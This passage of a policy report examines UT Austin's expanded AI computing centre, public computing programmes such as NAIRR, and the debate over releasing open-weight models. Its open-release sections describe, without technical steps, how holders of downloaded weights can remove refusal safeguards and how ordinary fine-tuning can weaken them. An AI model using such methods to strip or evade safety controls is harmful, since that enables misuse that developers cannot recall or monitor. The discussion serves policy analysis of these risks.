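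UT Austin's expansion looks small beside the industry's figures for 2026. In *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, in the third quarter alone, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That is more than 3,000 times the computing power of Vista's GPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the best-resourced developers together probably have less than half of the world's AI computing power, but their share is growing.

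So universities cannot compete to train the most capable models, and going from 600 to 1,000 GPUs doesn't change that. But they can do useful research on data and methods, as the DataComp-LM and OpenThoughts teams did. Kaplan's statement also gives this view some support, since he wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities and that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have usually been too high.

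This is less encouraging for universities than it sounds, because companies also do research on data and methods, and they can run many more experiments. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. With limited computing, Li and colleagues could not test all of their methods at larger sizes or train anything above 7 billion parameters. Raoof and colleagues had enough to try reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, on an 8-billion-parameter model but not on their 32-billion-parameter one, so they don't know whether the same recipe would work at the larger size. Universities can offer published results, which require enough computing for careful experiments but not as much as Anthropic or Google has.

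Dimakis's argument was about safety, but these projects mostly made models more capable. Their open data may indirectly help other researchers study safety. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended that publicly funded computing favor work companies are likely to neglect, such as examining large models and making them safer and more secure. The center's published criteria for granting computing time do not prioritize such work.

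## Disputes over access and over releasing models

More GPUs would let UT Austin's researchers run more experiments, but would leave open who should have access to the computers and whether it is safe to publish the resulting models.

### A campus cluster or a shared one

When a university reserves GPUs for its own people, they compete for time only with each other. UT News calls the frequency of access at UT's center "unrivaled by any university". The university can also give priority to work it values, such as a medical project that needs hundreds of GPUs at once. Horizon weakens this second advantage, because it is shared by researchers across the country and accepts much larger jobs than TACC normally allows on Vista.

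A cluster may also attract people, as Sanghavi expected. Stanford HAI found that new AI PhDs were equally likely to choose academia or industry in 2011, but by 2020 nearly 70 percent went to companies. It lists access to computing as one of the reasons. Companies also pay far more, so GPUs alone would not reverse the trend. If a professor moves to UT Austin from another university, UT Austin gains, but academic research as a whole may not.

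A campus cluster also excludes most people. Atlas Wang acknowledged at the launch that only a small group could use the center's GPUs. He told The Daily Texan that AI models depend on data from their users, so nobody can blame a model for being privileged if only privileged people use it. His plan for a cheaper model would let more people use the center's results, but they still could not train their own large models.

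Hanna Hajishirzi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who works with Ai2, is more concerned with who can do the research. In Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure*, Hajishirzi hoped that access would extend beyond a few nonprofits and "only a few universities", because researchers could answer many of the open questions together. Hajishirzi thought wider access would require new public machines and probably subsidies for commercial providers.

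UT Austin has both kinds of computing, since TACC opens much of its capacity, including time on Vista, to outsiders. After the expansion, the center's reserved share will be only about a fifth of TACC's GPUs. Reserving that share still raises a question of fairness, because the Texas Legislature put $20 million of public money into GPUs that only one university's researchers can use.

### Public computing in late 2026

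The main national alternative is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects researchers with computers, data and AI models from government agencies, universities and companies. NSF and other agencies launched a pilot in January 2024. TACC contributed Frontera and Lonestar6, two of the first six supercomputers chosen for the pilot (TACC, 2024). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years.

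NSF is now turning the pilot into a lasting program. In September 2026 it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations center with TACC. Bruch says the center will coordinate the organizations that supply computing, build a single portal, and train and support users. At $7 million a year, the award would not buy many GPUs, so NAIRR will depend on machines funded from other budgets. Stanzione expects the NSF facility built around Horizon to provide much of what NAIRR users need. TACC is helping to run the national program while hosting a cluster reserved for its own campus.

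NSF also announced a $100 million program of state and regional AI computing hubs on August 4, 2026. It will start with ten hubs, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). If NSF divided the money equally, each hub would get $10 million, half of what the Texas Legislature gave toward the center's new GPUs. NSF expects state governments, companies and philanthropists to take part, so a hub could have more to spend than its federal grant.

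State schemes were at an early stage when Marketplace described them in October 2025. California had started an initiative called CalCompute to look into a public GPU cluster for startups and nonprofit researchers, and New York had a pilot.

Demand for all of these programs is growing. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* warns that hardware costs and the number of researchers who rely on shared computing are rising faster than public investment. Long waits for national machines would strengthen the case for campus clusters. But if NAIRR could provide GPUs within days, a university would have less reason to reserve its own, especially if its GPUs sometimes sat idle. For now, it seems sensible to use local GPUs for frequent small experiments and shared machines for occasional large ones.

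### Why open release might be safer

The best argument for Dimakis's "safest way" claim is that outsiders can check a developer's work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that researchers with a model's weights can look for faults, compare its behavior with the developer's claims and study how it works inside. Companies and governments can also run the model on their own computers to find weaknesses in their software.

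Independent research is especially valuable when a company has a reason not to publish. Stella Biderman, the executive director of the nonprofit EleutherAI, told Marketplace that AI companies may avoid publishing findings that could lead to regulation or lawsuits, and compared this to tobacco companies and lung cancer. EleutherAI wanted to study how to prevent a model from giving instructions for biological weapons. Outsiders cannot freely run such experiments on closed commercial models, so EleutherAI built its own from scratch. The need for this kind of independent research is a better safety argument for training models at universities than the university's own claim about interpretability.

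Openness might also make power less concentrated. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a coalition led by NVIDIA and Microsoft, which includes Meta and Palantir, had called on policymakers to promote open-weight models. In a letter published by Microsoft (2026), the companies argue that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They add that people can breach or misuse closed models too, and that outsiders may not notice. The companies have commercial reasons to say this. NVIDIA, for example, sells chips to people who run their own models.

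David Atkinson, who teaches at UT Austin's business school and used to be an in-house lawyer at Ai2, argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025) that open generative AI has not broken the power of the dominant companies and may strengthen it. Dimakis's own list of DataComp's users, which included Apple and Meta, gives this view some support.

### Why it might be more dangerous

Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Websites can take down their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can keep using and sharing it. Whoever holds the weights can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Removing them is much easier with an open-weight model than with a closed one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Most users lack the skill or the motive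 to remove safeguards, so the main concern is a small number of determined people.

A company that runs a closed model can monitor its use, block a customer and correct a fault for everyone at once. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data made models less safe. Any university that adapts an open model for its own research could have this problem.

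Closed models are not perfectly secure either, as the companies pointed out in their letter. If someone stole a closed model's weights, the public would face much the same dangers as with an open model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no publicly confirmed theft of such weights as of December 2025, though it warns that some companies' security may not stop the most capable attackers. The risk of theft is a reason to improve security but a weak reason to publish the weights, since publishing would certainly make them available to everyone.

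Dimakis does not answer this objection in the center's announcement, his DataComp slides or the abstract of his talk as director. The precautions in the slides concern the training data, not misuse of a finished model.

### How much risk open weights add

Releasing a dangerous model adds little risk if people can already do the same harm with other models or technologies. Researchers therefore try to measure "marginal risk", the extra risk that a particular release creates. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who helped write a paper on the subject, discussed the US government's position in Tech Brew's *Stanford researcher sees finance, medicine benefiting from open-source AI*. In 2024 a Commerce Department agency had concluded that the government should monitor open models but did not yet have evidence to justify strong restrictions. The agency was assessing much weaker models than today's.

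More recently, OpenAI tested gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025, by deliberately modifying the models to make them more harmful. It reported that they still did not reach its thresholds for high capability. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI concluded that they were not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. This supports the defenders of openness, but OpenAI was applying its own standards to its own product. Transformer also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable tests.

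Even accurate tests of marginal risk can mislead if developers look at one release at a time. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each release may seem acceptable, but the total increase after ten releases could be large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this effect. It also estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, which gives researchers only a little time to find dangerous abilities in closed models and prepare for them.

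Researchers still disagree about the size of the risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones and how well their safeguards will work. It also warns that some models might enable serious misuse if developers released their weights, even with safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a similar warning but adds that other models might be very dangerous whether or not their weights are open.

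Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese AI safety organization Concordia AI and the open-weight model developer Z.AI, take a position between the two sides. They think misuse of the largest open models is mainly a concern with well-resourced groups, because running and modifying such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. They also find no substantial evidence that open release makes people more likely to lose control of an AI system. Still, they want stricter limits on the abilities of a model whose weights will be public, because its developer cannot add most controls later. Z.AI's support for stricter limits is somewhat more credible because the company has an interest in continuing to release models.

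### Small models and open data

The objection is strongest for the weights of highly capable models, which the center is not equipped to build. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models that are "not capable enough to be dangerous". (Tse and colleagues cite this judgment without the condition, so it seems to cover any model.) *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also recommends that policymakers treat advanced open-weight models separately and make openness depend on demonstrated safety.

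The 7-billion-parameter models from DataComp-LM and OpenThoughts are far less capable than the best current models. Releasing a similar model today would add little risk, since people can already download much stronger ones. But size is only a rough guide to risk. The center also works on biosciences, and a small model trained for one biological task could do it better than a much larger general model. The developers of such a model should judge its risk by what it can do.

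Data studies mostly avoid the problem of removable safeguards, but they can help others build more capable models, and publishing the data creates legal and ethical problems. Atkinson argues that openness does not excuse copyright infringement or privacy violations, and would make an exception only for genuine noncommercial research under strict conditions. Atkinson also cites an investigation by David Thiel, published by Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, which found that developers had trained image generators on child abuse material. Openness lets outsiders search a dataset for such material, but removing it from the original does not remove it from copies people have already downloaded.

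Open research on data could also make open models safer. If developers remove harmful material before training, the model may never learn dangerous knowledge that safeguards would otherwise have to block. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this was up to ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defenses added after training, though it could remove some useful abilities too. Researchers can study this trade-off by comparing small models, as the DataComp-LM team did to study data quality. A university cluster is well suited to this work, which would connect Dimakis's research on data more directly with his claim about safety.

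### What would change people's minds

People who oppose releasing the most capable models might accept more releases if independent testers could show that safeguards survive deliberate tampering. Testers cannot yet do this reliably. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists estimating a model's worst behavior after realistic tampering as an unsolved problem. Common standards for tests before release would also help by letting outsiders compare OpenAI's results with those of DeepSeek or Alibaba.

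Defenders of openness would have reason to reconsider if tests showed that an open model gave people a dangerous ability they could not get elsewhere, or if someone used one to cause serious harm that a closed model's controls would have prevented. But developers cannot see how people use a downloaded model, so a lack of known incidents is weak evidence that the model is safe. Waiting for an incident is also risky, because nobody could withdraw the model afterward.
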